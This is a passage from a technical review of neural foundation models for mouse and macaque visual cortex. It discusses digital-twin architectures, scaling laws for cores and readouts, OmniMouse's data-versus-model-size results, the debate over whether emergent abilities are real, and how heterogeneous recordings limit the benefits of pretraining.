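1. The perspective module uses the position of the mouse's eye to estimate how the film looks from the animal's point of view. The head is fixed in place, but an eye movement still shifts the picture on the retina.
2. The modulation module receives the mouse's running speed and pupil size. Both are related to how alert the animal is, which affects how strongly its neurons respond to the same picture.
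3. The core combines the film with these signals and computes features that depend on both the current frame and earlier ones.
4. The readout takes the core's features at one point in the visual field for each neuron and multiplies them by that neuron's weights.

The core is a recurrent and convolutional network rather than a plain transformer. Wang and colleagues describe two versions. The first combines convolutions with long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that updates an internal memory at every frame. The second, which they released to other researchers, adds a convolutional form of the vision transformer, so it uses some attention but keeps the recurrent memory.

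*AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) reports that the core was trained on recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The mice watched clips of action films such as *Mad Max*, over 900 minutes in all. Mice see little detail but respond strongly to movement, which action films have plenty of. For each new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the core and fitted the other modules to a recording from that animal.

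Mineault and colleagues report that with the frozen core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse were enough to match a model trained from scratch on 76 minutes from the same mouse. That saves an hour per animal, so after 15 new mice the time saved would equal the 900 minutes of recording used to train the core. In the motor cortex, NDT3's advantage from pretraining disappeared once it had about 1.5 hours of target data. The comparison of 16 and 76 minutes doesn't show whether the advantage of a shared visual core would also disappear with longer recordings.

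### Stimuli the model had not seen

A model trained on natural films can predict responses to similar films well without learning what drives each neuron. For example, an object's edges and surface usually move together in films, so a model could wrongly attribute to one a response caused by the other. This error would rarely affect its predictions until it was tested on artificial stimuli.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested the model on new types of stimulus, such as patterns of coherent motion and visual noise. According to their abstract, the model, trained on natural videos, predicted the responses successfully. Bai contrasts this with earlier models of visual cortex, which could simulate responses only to the types of stimulus in their training data. This is stronger evidence for the core than a high score on new film clips would be, though the mice were still head-fixed in front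 of a screen.

A companion study, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), tested how well a twin could estimate which pairs of neurons respond alike. As a benchmark, the researchers showed mice 30 film clips ten times each and calculated the correlation between every two neurons' responses. The twin's estimates were closer to this benchmark than estimates based on recorded responses to only six clips, although its training data had included none of the 30. A twin can also predict responses to any amount of film, and Ding and colleagues used its predictions for 250 new ten-second clips, about 42 minutes, in their main analysis.

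They also checked which orientation of a moving pattern each neuron preferred. The predicted and measured tuning curves agreed closely for neurons with a clear preference, which were more than half of those they could match. The visual-field location that the readout learned for each neuron also correlated strongly with the location measured in standard tests with dots. However, Ding and colleagues trained their twin on artificial videos as well as natural ones, so these checks are better evidence of accuracy than of transfer to new stimuli.

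### Cell types and connections

The main twin in both studies represents one mouse from MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons' activity and then imaged roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with an electron microscope. The images show the shapes of individual neurons and the synapses that connect them. Fourteen recordings of this mouse covered an estimated 75,909 different neurons. Researchers manually matched almost 14,000 of them to cells in the microscope images.

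Wang and colleagues report that the twin accurately predicted neurons' anatomical types, features of their dendrites (the branches that receive signals), and their connections. The core's training data included no anatomy, so this information must have come from how the neurons responded to films.

The predictions about which neurons connect are statistical tendencies and fall far short of a wiring diagram. Ding and colleagues took 148 neurons whose axons (output fibres) experts had carefully traced, and identified 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. The best comparison was with neurons whose dendrites passed within 5 micrometres of the same axon without forming a synapse, since these could have connected. Connected neurons' responses to films were more similar to those of the neuron that the axon belonged to than the responses of these unconnected neighbours were. The neighbours'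 responses were in turn more similar than those of neurons farther from the axon.

Ding and colleagues used the split readout to test which kind of similarity between neurons was associated with their connections. Neurons with similar channel weights respond to similar features, while neurons with nearby readout points respond to the same part of the visual field. Both kinds of similarity made it more likely that an axon and a dendrite would run close together. But among axons and dendrites that were already close, only similarity in features was associated with more synapses. In V1, those from neurons that responded to nearby parts of the visual field formed slightly fewer synapses.

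The associations are weak for individual pairs of cells. Across 6,608 connected pairs, the correlation between the similarity of two neurons' responses and the size of their synapse was 0.032, or about 0.1% of the variance. The tendency for similar neurons to connect is still well supported, because Ding and colleagues also found it using recorded responses instead of the twin's predictions.

These results look better than those for POYO+, whose neuron embeddings contained almost no usable information about brain regions in new mice. Readout weights may be easier to compare because they all apply to the features of one frozen core. But the anatomical tests used only one mouse, so they don't show that a classifier trained on one mouse's readout weights would work on another's.

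### How a readout improves with recording time

The readout and the core need different amounts of data. Mineault and colleagues first considered an ideal case in which the core is already correct and only the readout has to learn. A neuron's response is then a weighted sum of M features plus random noise. If we scale the responses so that the weighted sum has a variance of 1, and call the variance of the noise s², the derivation takes three steps:

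1. After N observations, the remaining uncertainty about each weight, expressed as a variance, is about s²/(N + Ms²). This approximation requires many more observations than weights.
2. The uncertainties of the M weights add up, so the expected error in predicting the noise-free response is Ms²/(N + Ms²).
3. FEVE is one minus this error, because the response without noise has a variance of 1.

This gives

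FEVE ≈ N / (N + Ms²)

Their printed derivation has an extra factor of M in an intermediate step, but this final formula is correct. With 100 features and noise nine times as large as the signal, FEVE reaches 0.5 after 900 observations, 0.8 after 3,600 and 0.9 after 8,100. Doubling the number of features would double the observations needed to reach each value, which is another reason to keep readouts small.

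Mineault and colleagues then rewrite the formula using the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is zero. With natural logarithms, N/(N + Ms²) is exactly σ(log N − log M − log s²). For real recordings, they let the slope vary and use recording time t in place of N:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

The slope a determines how quickly FEVE rises, and c determines how early the rise starts. In the ideal case, a is 1. The same shape also appeared in simulations of neurons that produce random spikes, where the derivation applies only approximately.

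### How the core limits every readout

A real core never supplies exactly the features that neurons respond to. For example, some V1 neurons respond to an edge whichever side is bright. If the core supplied only the brightness of each pixel, no weighted sum of its outputs could reproduce this, however long the recording. Mineault and colleagues simulated such cases by hiding some features from the readout. The whole curve became lower and levelled off at the share of the response that the remaining features could explain. It also rose later, because the hidden part of the response acted as extra noise.

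The full law is

FEVE = R²_core × σ(a log t + b log R²_core + c)

R²_core = σ(a_core log(t × neurons) + c_core)

- R²_core is the highest FEVE that a readout can reach with this core, even with unlimited recording of its neuron.
- The term b log R²_core describes how much a poor core delays the readout's learning.
- The amount of data for the core is recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, since all of them help to train it. For the readout, only the time for its own neuron counts.
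- a_core and c_core have the same roles for the core as a and c have for the readout.

They fitted these formulas to two sets of curves published by Lurz and colleagues. The law for incorrect cores matched the curves from several fixed cores, which suited mouse V1 to varying degrees, with an R² of 0.997. The full law, which has five free parameters, matched the curves from networks that learned the core and readout together, with an R² of 0.996. In that fit, the slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core.

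The meaning of these slopes depends on the base of the logarithm, which Mineault and colleagues do not state for the fits. Natural logarithms are more likely, because the derivation works only with them and the fitted readout slope of 1.13 is then close to the theoretical value of 1. If the fits used base 10, the equivalent natural-log slope would be 0.49, which is much further from the theory.

Increasing the input to σ by one unit raises its value from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.73 to 0.88. That increase takes about 2.4 times as much data for a readout (e^(1/1.13)) and about 790 times as much for the core (e^(1/0.15)). If the logarithm is base 10 rather than natural, the factors would be 7.7 and 4.6 million.

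The next table gives the value of each σ term after an increase in data, starting from 0.50.

| Increase in data | Readout term | Core term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 10 times | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 times | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The law is also related to the power laws for language models. If a σ term has the value p, the ratio of what is missing to what the model has is (1 − p)/p. This ratio falls as a power of the amount of data, whose exponent is the slope. Halving it takes 1.8 times as much data for a readout and about 100 times as much for a core. The core's exponent of 0.15 is about half the data exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated for language models.

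### Why pooling helps

Suppose a core has a ceiling of 0.70 and one neuron's readout term is 0.80, so the neuron's FEVE is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. This example leaves out the delay that a poor core causes. Recording the neuron for twice as long raises its readout term to 0.90 and its FEVE to 0.63. Doubling the time again raises its FEVE to about 0.67, but further recording to fit the readout can't raise it above 0.70.

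Training the core on eight times as much data instead raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.76 and the neuron's FEVE from 0.56 to 0.61, without any extra recording of that neuron. This gain is smaller than that from the first doubling of recording time, but it applies to every neuron that uses the core. The extra data can also come from other mice, which a laboratory can keep adding for years, so it isn't limited to what one animal can supply, which could never be hundreds of times as many neuron-hours. Only a neuron's own data can train its readout, but the readout learns quickly.

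Separating the core from the readouts explains how a model with a shared core and 16 minutes of data from a new mouse could match one trained from scratch on 76 minutes. The model trained from scratch had to learn both the core and the readout from one animal, whereas the model with a shared core could use its 16 minutes mainly to learn the location of each neuron's receptive field and which existing features the neuron responds to most.

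The core's slope deserves more caution than the readout's. It comes from one study of mouse V1 responding to still images, and theory doesn't predict its value. The formula also assumes that the core would eventually become perfect with enough data. If the network used by Lurz and colleagues could never exceed, say, 0.8, its curve would flatten near that ceiling, and the formula would fit the flattening with a very shallow slope. A better architecture might then provide an improvement that appears to require hundreds of times as much data.

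Measuring the core's data in neuron-hours is a further simplification, since more time, more neurons and more mice may not help equally. Mineault and colleagues note that the formula could have separate slopes for time, neurons, animals and stimulus variety. To estimate these slopes, researchers would need experiments that vary each factor.

### The time needed to explain 80%

Mineault and colleagues also estimated how long researchers would need to record to build good twins. They collected results from ten studies and fitted the law FEVE = σ(a log t + c) separately to mouse V1, macaque V1 and macaque V4, a later visual area that responds to more complex shapes. They extended each curve to an average FEVE of 80%, which gave projected recording times of 2.8 hours for macaque V1, 8.3 hours for mouse V1 and 25.7 hours for macaque V4.

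A single session with temporarily inserted Neuropixels probes lasts at most 3 to 4 hours. That would be long enough for macaque V1 but not for the other two areas. For V4, experimenters would probably have to follow the same neurons for days, with implanted electrodes or calcium imaging. Mineault and colleagues expect shared cores to reduce the recording time needed. They tentatively conclude that 2 to 3 hours per neuron should be enough for good models of mouse and macaque visual areas, though areas late in the visual pathway may need more.

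They point out several weaknesses in the projections. The ten studies used different images and processed their data differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Nine used natural images, and the study by Wang and colleagues used natural films. The test stimuli generally resembled the training stimuli, so the projections are a best case. A model might reach 80% on natural images and do much worse on other stimuli.

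When a study reported only a correlation, Mineault and colleagues squared it to approximate FEVE. This works only if the correlation was already corrected for noise, because noise otherwise keeps even a perfect model's squared correlation below 1. Including uncorrected values would make the models look worse than they are and could make the projected times too long.

The choice of neurons has the opposite effect. Du and colleagues recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice but analysed only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. This is sensible, since FEVE is hard to measure for the others, but the result applies to only about half of the recorded cells. Olshausen and Field once estimated that we don't know what 85% of V1 is doing. A FEVE of 80% would not reduce that figure to 20%, because their estimate also allowed for neurons that rarely fire or that electrodes can't reach.

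Du and colleagues showed their mice between 32,440 and 52,868 images at 7.5 a second, which takes 1.2 to 2 hours, and their model explained over 70% of the explainable variance. That makes 80% in mouse V1 look attainable, but it isn't an independent test of the projection, because their results were among those used to fit the curve. Willeke and colleagues ran a much larger study, but they report single-trial correlations instead of FEVE, so their results can't test the projection either. Their results are consistent with a shallow slope for the core, though. Training on about 60,000 neurons from eight mice already gave good predictions, and training on many more sessions improved them modestly.

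## Data against model size in 323 mouse recordings

Studies of neural foundation models often enlarge the dataset and the network together, which makes it hard to tell which one produced an improvement. Willeke and colleagues varied them separately, in the most systematic study so far of how models of single neurons scale. Like the digital twin of Wang and colleagues, their model, OmniMouse, covers the mouse visual cortex. They conclude that a shortage of recordings limits these models, and that enlarging the network beyond a moderate size adds little. They also suggest that much larger datasets might suddenly give such models new abilities, as seems to have happened with language models.

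### 150 billion samples

The 323 sessions come from 73 mice that watched a screen with their heads held still and could run on a treadmill. They saw clips from feature films, sports videos, photographs and artificial patterns such as moving stripes. A microscope filmed excitatory neurons, the kind that make other neurons more likely to fire, and a camera followed one eye. The dataset also contains running speed, pupil size and its rate of change, and the pupil's horizontal and vertical position.

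Many of the recordings come from earlier projects. Enigma's *Subsets and references*, a catalogue of these sources, lists two projects with 75 sessions each, from 12 and 14 mice. The sessions are unevenly spread across the mice, and ten mice together supplied more than 100 of them. Each session covers between 4,210 and 11,284 neurons.

Willeke and colleagues count 3.1 million neurons, but the number of distinct cells is probably lower. The microscope often scanned planes only 5 micrometres apart, so one cell could appear in several planes and be counted more than once. Repeated sessions with the same mouse can also include some of the same cells.

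The "150B neural tokens" in the paper's title are samples, one value per neuron per frame. At 8 samples a second, a common rate in these recordings, they amount to about 5 million neuron-hours, more than six times the total used in *BrainWideBench*.

### One network and 119 masks

OmniMouse works on windows of two seconds. For each window, the training program picks 4,096 of the session's neurons at random, and the network has to predict the last second of activity for up to 3,072 of them. The program also picks one of 119 masks, which determine what the network receives. The masks combine four kinds of information:

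- Earlier activity: the network receives what the neurons did in the first second and forecasts the next one.
- Other neurons: it receives the activity of up to 1,024 neurons that it doesn't have to predict, including their activity during the target second.
- The film, either in full or in part.
- Running and pupil measurements: it either receives all of them or has to decode them from the neural activity.

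One set of weights can therefore forecast neural activity, fill in missing neurons, predict responses to a film or decode behavior, and the researchers can compare how each task improves with data.

The network works at 30 samples a second, faster than the microscopes record, so the researchers interpolated the values in between. In forecasting, an interpolated value from just before the target second could be partly based on the first value within that second, and the network's forecast could draw on that value. The masks therefore always hide the last sixth of a second before the target.

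The network turns each neuron's activity in a window into up to 11 tokens, built much as in POYO+, and adds learned vectors for the neuron, the session and the mouse. Cross-attention compresses these tokens, up to 45,056 in total, into 4,096 latents. A small video transformer converts the film into tokens, which the main transformer combines with the latents. The network then predicts neural activity and behavior using queries for individual neurons and behavioral variables. The training loss is the Poisson loss for the neurons plus a tenth of the squared error for behavior.

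Model design made a large difference. Willeke and colleagues trained several models on the same eight sessions, and OmniMouse reached a correlation of 0.18 in forecasting, compared with 0.12 for MtM. This comparison slightly favors OmniMouse because MtM did not receive the running and pupil measurements. In decoding behavior, OmniMouse averaged 0.59, compared with 0.55 for POYO+ and 0.53 for CEBRA, although both did better than OmniMouse on running speed.

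### Five sizes and five amounts of data

The names of the five OmniMouse models refer only to the size of the main transformer. The next table also gives the number of parameters that the sessions share, and the total including the vectors for neurons, sessions and mice. These vectors contain 779 million parameters in every model.

| Model | Layers | Width | Main transformer | All shared parameters | With neuron, session and mouse vectors |
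|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2 | 256 | 1.7M | 6M | 785M |
| 5M | 6 | 256 | 5.1M | 10.4M | 789M |
| 20M | 6 | 512 | 19.1M | 29.1M | 808M |
| 80M | 12 | 768 | 88M | 115M | 894M |
| 300M | 24 | 1,024 | 308M | 348M | 1,127M |

The researchers trained all five models on the full dataset to measure the effect of model size. To measure the effect of data, they trained the 5M, 20M and 80M models on 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions, with each set containing all the sessions in the smaller ones. They tested every model on held-out parts of recordings from the same seven mice and scored it by single-trial correlation.

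The graphs of performance against computing have far more than five points because the researchers saved a copy of each network every 20,000 training steps, over at least 250,000 steps, and gave each copy a short final phase of training at a falling learning rate. This method saves a lot of computing. But the points from one run all come from the same network at different stages of training, so they provide less evidence about the effect of model size than the same number of separately trained networks would.

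The next table gives the correlations for the smallest and largest datasets. "Other neurons" means the model receives the activity of 256 neurons outside the target group.

| Model | Sessions | Forecasting | Forecasting with film | Other neurons | Other neurons with film | Pupil position | Pupil size | Running speed | Behavior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
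| 1M | 323 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 5M | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 20M | 323 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 80M | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 300M | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The 80M model, which the Enigma Project's *OmniMouse-80M* calls the flagship, was the best or tied for best on every score but one. Its correlation of 0.25 in forecasting corresponds to about 6% of the variance in the neurons' activity, while its average correlation of 0.77 for behavior corresponds to about 59%. Running speed and pupil size affect thousands of neurons at once, so a decoder can average out much of the noise in individual cells, but a forecast has to match each cell separately.

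### How much came from data

The forecasting score rose from 0.18 for the 5M model trained on 8 sessions to 0.25 for the 80M model trained on 323, and the behavior average rose from 0.59 to 0.77. The second model had about 40 times as many training sessions and 11 times as many shared parameters. Comparing both with the 5M model trained on 323 sessions splits the gain between data and size, because that model differs from the first only in its data and from the second only in its size.

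| Score | Gain from data | Gain from size | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 0.03 | 57% |
| Forecasting with film | 0.07 | 0.02 | 78% |
| Other neurons | 0.03 | 0.01 | 75% |
| Other neurons with film | 0.08 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Pupil position | 0.08 | 0.04 | 67% |
| Pupil size | 0.08 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Running speed | 0.13 | 0.18 | 42% |
| Behavior average | 0.10 | 0.08 | 56% |

These shares are rough because the published scores have only two decimals. Rounding alone could put data's share of the forecasting gain anywhere from about 43% to 71%.

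The two contributions also depend on the order of the steps. The table adds the sessions first and then enlarges the network. The opposite order would start by training the 80M model on eight sessions. Willeke and colleagues report that larger models needed a minimum amount of data before they outperformed smaller ones, so this step would probably have brought no improvement, and the whole gain would be attributed to data. The contributions can't really be separated, because the larger network helps only when there are enough recordings to train it.

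Network size still mattered a good deal below 80M. Training on forty times as many sessions, a little over five doublings, improved the 5M model by about 0.008 per doubling in forecasting and 0.019 in decoding behavior. Going from 5M to 80M, about three and a half doublings of the shared parameters, added about 0.009 per doubling in forecasting and 0.023 in decoding behavior. In forecasting with film, though, doubling the data helped about twice as much as doubling the network's size. But doubling the size is much faster than doubling the number of sessions, which takes years of surgery and imaging.

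Training the 5M model on forty times as much data improved its forecasts by less than 0.06, the gap between OmniMouse and MtM on eight sessions. Even allowing for the extra inputs, a better design can apparently improve forecasts as much as hundreds of additional recordings.

### Is OmniMouse limited by data?

Willeke and colleagues call the models data-limited for two reasons. First, the 300M model did no better than the 80M model on the neural tasks, apart from a difference of 0.01 on one score, and the 300M model's loss flattened or began to rise as it overfitted. Second, adding sessions improved every score at every model size they tried, and larger models gained more. This second result would be expected if the larger networks had unused capacity.

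They say that this "inverts the standard AI scaling story", in which larger networks drive most of the progress. The contrast with language models is weaker than this suggests, because Gopher, for example, was also limited more by its data than by its size. But Gopher's developers could get more text.

The number of samples doesn't explain the shortage either. OmniMouse has about 1,300 samples for each shared parameter of the 80M model, while Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed the larger Gopher, had about 20 tokens per parameter. A calcium sample must therefore provide far less useful training information than a word. Consecutive samples from one neuron overlap, neurons in the same region partly duplicate one another, and much of the rest is noise. Willeke and colleagues suggest that redundancy is why 60,000 neurons from eight mice already give good predictions. They also suspect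 that the films were not varied enough, so another thousand hours of similar recordings might add little even though the model is "data-limited".

A noise ceiling could produce the same flattening. The scores are not corrected for it, and nobody knows where it is for most of these tasks. The best score for predicting neurons from the film and other neurons is 0.37. If the ceiling were 0.40, neither more data nor a larger network would help much, but if it were 0.80, the model would be less than halfway there. The 80M model was still improving between 64 and 323 sessions, so it can't have reached the ceiling at 64, but it might be close at 323.

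When a model receives only the film, repeated clips can be used to estimate the ceiling, the best score any model could reach. The ceiling is much harder to estimate for forecasting future activity from past activity, because a brain never returns to exactly the same state and so there are no true repeats. The best possible forecast depends on how much of the future activity the recorded neurons determine.

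Some parts of the network may also have grown too little. All five models describe each neuron with a vector of the same width and have ten layers in the video transformer. The paper lists the same learning rate for all five sizes, although larger networks often train better with a lower one. A 300M model with settings chosen for its size might have done better. The published results show that enlarging this particular transformer stopped helping, but they don't rule out gains from other larger models.

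Leaving the neuron vectors out of the size count has a similar effect. Shared parameters grow by a factor of 58 from the smallest model to the largest, but total parameters grow by less than 50%. Leaving the vectors out is reasonable, since any one recording uses only the vectors of its own neurons. But a power law fitted to these results would have a very different exponent depending on which count is used.

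Behavior decoding levelled off later than the neural tasks. Its average score rose by 0.06 between the 5M and 20M models and by another 0.02 up to 80M, then fell by 0.01 at 300M. Willeke and colleagues note that the networks were still improving on behavior when training stopped, so the change from 80M to 300M may reflect training time more than model size. They expect larger networks to decode behavior better. If they are right, whether OmniMouse is limited by data depends on the task.

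### What the seven test mice leave open

The data-scaling curves have no points between 64 and 323 sessions, a fivefold increase. The claim that the 80M model kept improving beyond 100 sessions therefore depends on a single comparison, and the curve could have flattened at 150 sessions or still be rising at 323. A power law with a floor has three parameters, so fitting one to the five points would leave only two degrees of freedom to check the fit. Sessions also joined the sets in a largely random order, and because a few mice supplied so many of the recordings, a different order might have given a somewhat different curve.

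Because the seven test mice are in every training set, the curves can't show how well OmniMouse would work on a new mouse. They also don't fully isolate the value of other mice's recordings, because three of the seven had several sessions, and the researchers added more of these as the sets grew. Part of the improvement may come from these extra recordings of the test mice. In the motor cortex, extra recordings of the test animal helped much more than recordings from other animals. Separate curves for the three mice with added sessions and the four without would show whether the same happened here.

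The closest thing to a test on new mice uses Sensorium 2023, a public competition to predict how neurons in mouse visual cortex respond to films. The OmniMouse team froze the 80M network and fitted only new vectors for the competition's neurons and animals. The released model likewise includes session-specific weights only for the training sessions, and the weights for a new session start untrained. For comparison, the team trained the 5M model from scratch on the competition's recordings.

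| Model | New film clips | Other types of stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner, several networks averaged | 0.291 | 0.221 |
| 5M, trained on competition data only | 0.295 | 0.263 |
| 80M, pretrained and frozen | 0.313 | 0.274 |
| 5M, competition data only, five networks averaged | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| 80M, pretrained and frozen, five networks averaged | 0.327 | 0.288 |

Pretraining gave a single network a modest advantage. Averaging the predictions of five networks removed that advantage, and the small networks did slightly better on unfamiliar types of stimulus. Five 5M networks trained only to predict responses from film and behavior did best, scoring 0.332 and 0.296. The pretrained network was frozen, and further training of all its weights might have raised its scores. Still, in this comparison, pretraining on hundreds of additional sessions gave little benefit over using a few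 small networks trained on ten mice.

### Sudden new abilities

Willeke and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from more data look modest, but point out that modest gains in language models led to "phase transitions to qualitatively new abilities". Richer recordings might lead to similar transitions in models of the brain. If so, a shallow scaling curve would be a poor guide to what a much larger model could do.

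The idea goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. One can't predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For instance, small versions of GPT-3 seemed unable to do certain sums that the largest could.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L digits. If errors in different digits are independent, then

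probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong digits = L(1 − p)

Suppose the probability p of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as the models grow. For a five-digit answer, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A graph of fully correct answers can look as if the models suddenly learned arithmetic, even though they improved steadily.

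Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that the small models got a few answers right. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in a large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

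A pass/fail threshold can make gradual improvement in brain models look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale but a benchmark records only whether the score has passed some value. If a laboratory called a behavior decoder usable above a correlation of 0.72, the 5M OmniMouse model, at 0.69, would fail and the 20M model, at 0.75, would pass. The ability to decode behavior would then appear to emerge at 20 million parameters.

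But the scoring doesn't explain every jump in language models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on multiple-choice exams began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks from different random starting points to add numbers, and their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score.

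There is now also some evidence of a mechanism behind sudden gains in ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random starting points for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for much of the training, then rose sharply when parts of the network learned to attend to the right earlier tokens. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version saved just before the rise, that version gained most of the ability. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably, which can make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise concludes that the choice of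 score explains some reported cases but not others.

The analogy that Willeke and colleagues draw therefore has some basis. A transformer trained on brain recordings could also train for a long time without finding some useful pattern, such as which few neurons predict another one, and then learn it quickly. Their closest result is for running speed, where the correlation jumped from 0.57 to 0.73 between the 5M and 20M models, while the correlations for pupil position and pupil size barely changed. Correlation is a continuous score, so a threshold can't explain the jump. However, the smaller model could already decode running fairly well, and there is only one published value per size. Several runs from different starting points, with sizes between 5M and 20M, would show whether the jump is real.

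Willeke and colleagues expected larger networks to help more on harder tasks, as they do in language models. They made the tasks harder by giving the network a shorter history or fewer neighbouring neurons, but larger networks had no special advantage on them, which is further evidence against the analogy with language models.

The smooth curves are not evidence that a jump is coming. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that the performance of smaller models does not reveal, so the same curves would be equally consistent with a jump at 3,000 sessions and with no jump at all. It is also unclear what the new ability would be. Language models had trained on text full of arithmetic, translation and argument before they became good at them. The mice in these recordings watched films and ran on a treadmill, with no task to solve, so a network could become extremely good at predicting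 the recordings without any data from a mouse making a decision. The paper also questions whether the approach would transfer to more complex behavior.

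## Why additional sessions often help little

Most of the models described so far improved when researchers added sessions, but usually not by much. NDT3 did not clearly improve when its training data grew from 200 to 2,000 hours, and OmniMouse gained only modestly from hundreds of extra recordings. One possible reason is that recordings from other animals contain little that is useful for the target animal. In that case, researchers would need different recordings, or longer ones from each animal. Another possible reason is that the useful information is there but the network fails to extract it, in which case better networks could get more out of the recordings that laboratories already have.

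In their NDT3 study, Ye and colleagues illustrate a limit of the data with two noisy neurons, one that fires for leftward movements and one that fires for rightward ones. Other animals' recordings can teach a network that such neurons exist, but not which of these two is which. Suppose a neuron fires an average of 6 spikes during a movement in its preferred direction and 4 in the other. Identifying the preferred direction correctly 95% of the time then takes about seven movements each way, however many other animals the network has trained on. Real neurons have more complicated preferences, so identifying them takes more data. For most of the other proposed causes, it is harder to tell whether the data or the method is responsible.

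### Mismatched brain regions

*Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the small benefit of additional sessions to differences between them. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Inferring Spatiotemporal Structure through Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), describes the experiments in full. The experiments compare the repeated-site dataset, where every probe targets the same brain regions, with the Brainwide Map, whose sessions mostly cover different regions. If mismatched regions limit the benefit of pooling sessions, extra sessions should help less in the Brainwide Map.

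Jiang used an NDT with stitching layers and the four masks of MtM. It was pretrained on 20, 40, 60 and 84 sessions of the repeated-site data, and on 20 to 200 sessions of the Brainwide Map. When the repeated-site sessions increased from 20 to 84, the largest gain was 4.2%, in predicting neurons from others in the same region. Scores for predicting hidden neurons and regions rose less on the Brainwide Map, despite its larger pretraining pools. Forecasts of future activity improved on both datasets but levelled off at around 80 sessions. Decoding of the mouse's choice showed no clear trend on either.

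Jiang concludes that a greater mix of brain regions weakens scaling, but the comparison with models trained from scratch complicates this. In the next table, choice scores are accuracies and the other scores are in bits per spike. The pretrained scores are Jiang's best.

| Test | Repeated site, from scratch | Repeated site, pretrained | Gain | Brainwide Map, from scratch | Brainwide Map, pretrained | Gain |
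|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron from all others | 0.765 | 0.774 | 1.2% | 0.693 | 0.711 | 2.6% |
| Future activity | 0.256 | 0.275 | 7.4% | 0.309 | 0.334 | 8.1% |
| Neurons from other regions | 0.659 | 0.689 | 4.6% | 0.604 | 0.640 | 6.0% |
| Neuron from same region | 0.644 | 0.663 | 3.0% | 0.688 | 0.724 | 5.2% |
| Choice | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.2% | 0.781 | 0.823 | 5.4% |

Pretraining helped more on the Brainwide Map in every row, so mixed regions did not make it less useful overall. Much of the benefit there seems to have come from the first 20 sessions, leaving less for later sessions to add. The steepest repeated-site curve also started from a low point. Its gain was 4.2% over the 20-session model but only 3.0% over training from scratch, so the 20-session model was apparently worse than no pretraining on that test.

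The two datasets differ in their test mice as well as their brain regions. Jiang also chose the network's size, about 12 million shared parameters, using the repeated-site data, where it performed better than smaller and larger networks. Larger networks needed too much computing to train on the Brainwide Map, so the curves there could be flatter partly because the network was too small for more varied recordings.

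### Five sessions against 84

Even when the brain regions match, some sessions may be more useful than others. Jiang tested this on the repeated-site data, training only on forecasts of future activity. The selection works as follows:

1. Train 84 separate networks, one on each session in the pretraining pool.
2. Freeze the transformer in each network and fit new stitching layers to the training trials of a target session.
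3. Score all 84 networks on the target's validation trials and rank the pretraining sessions by these scores.
4. Pretrain new networks on the top-ranked session, the top two, and so on up to the top 40. Freeze them, fit new stitching layers, and score them on the target's test trials.

For comparison, Jiang also added sessions in random order, added them from worst-ranked to best, and trained on all 84. The next table shows the improvement over training from scratch for each of five target sessions. The first three results columns give the best score reached with any number of sessions.

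| Target session | Random order | Best-ranked first | Worst-ranked first | Top five only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 5.7% | 11.1% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| 85 | 11.3% | 18.9% | 9.4% | 16.9% |
| 86 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 87 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| 88 | 19.1% | 26.6% | 11.0% | 22.4% |
| Average | 9.5% | 14.0% | 5.4% | 12.0% |

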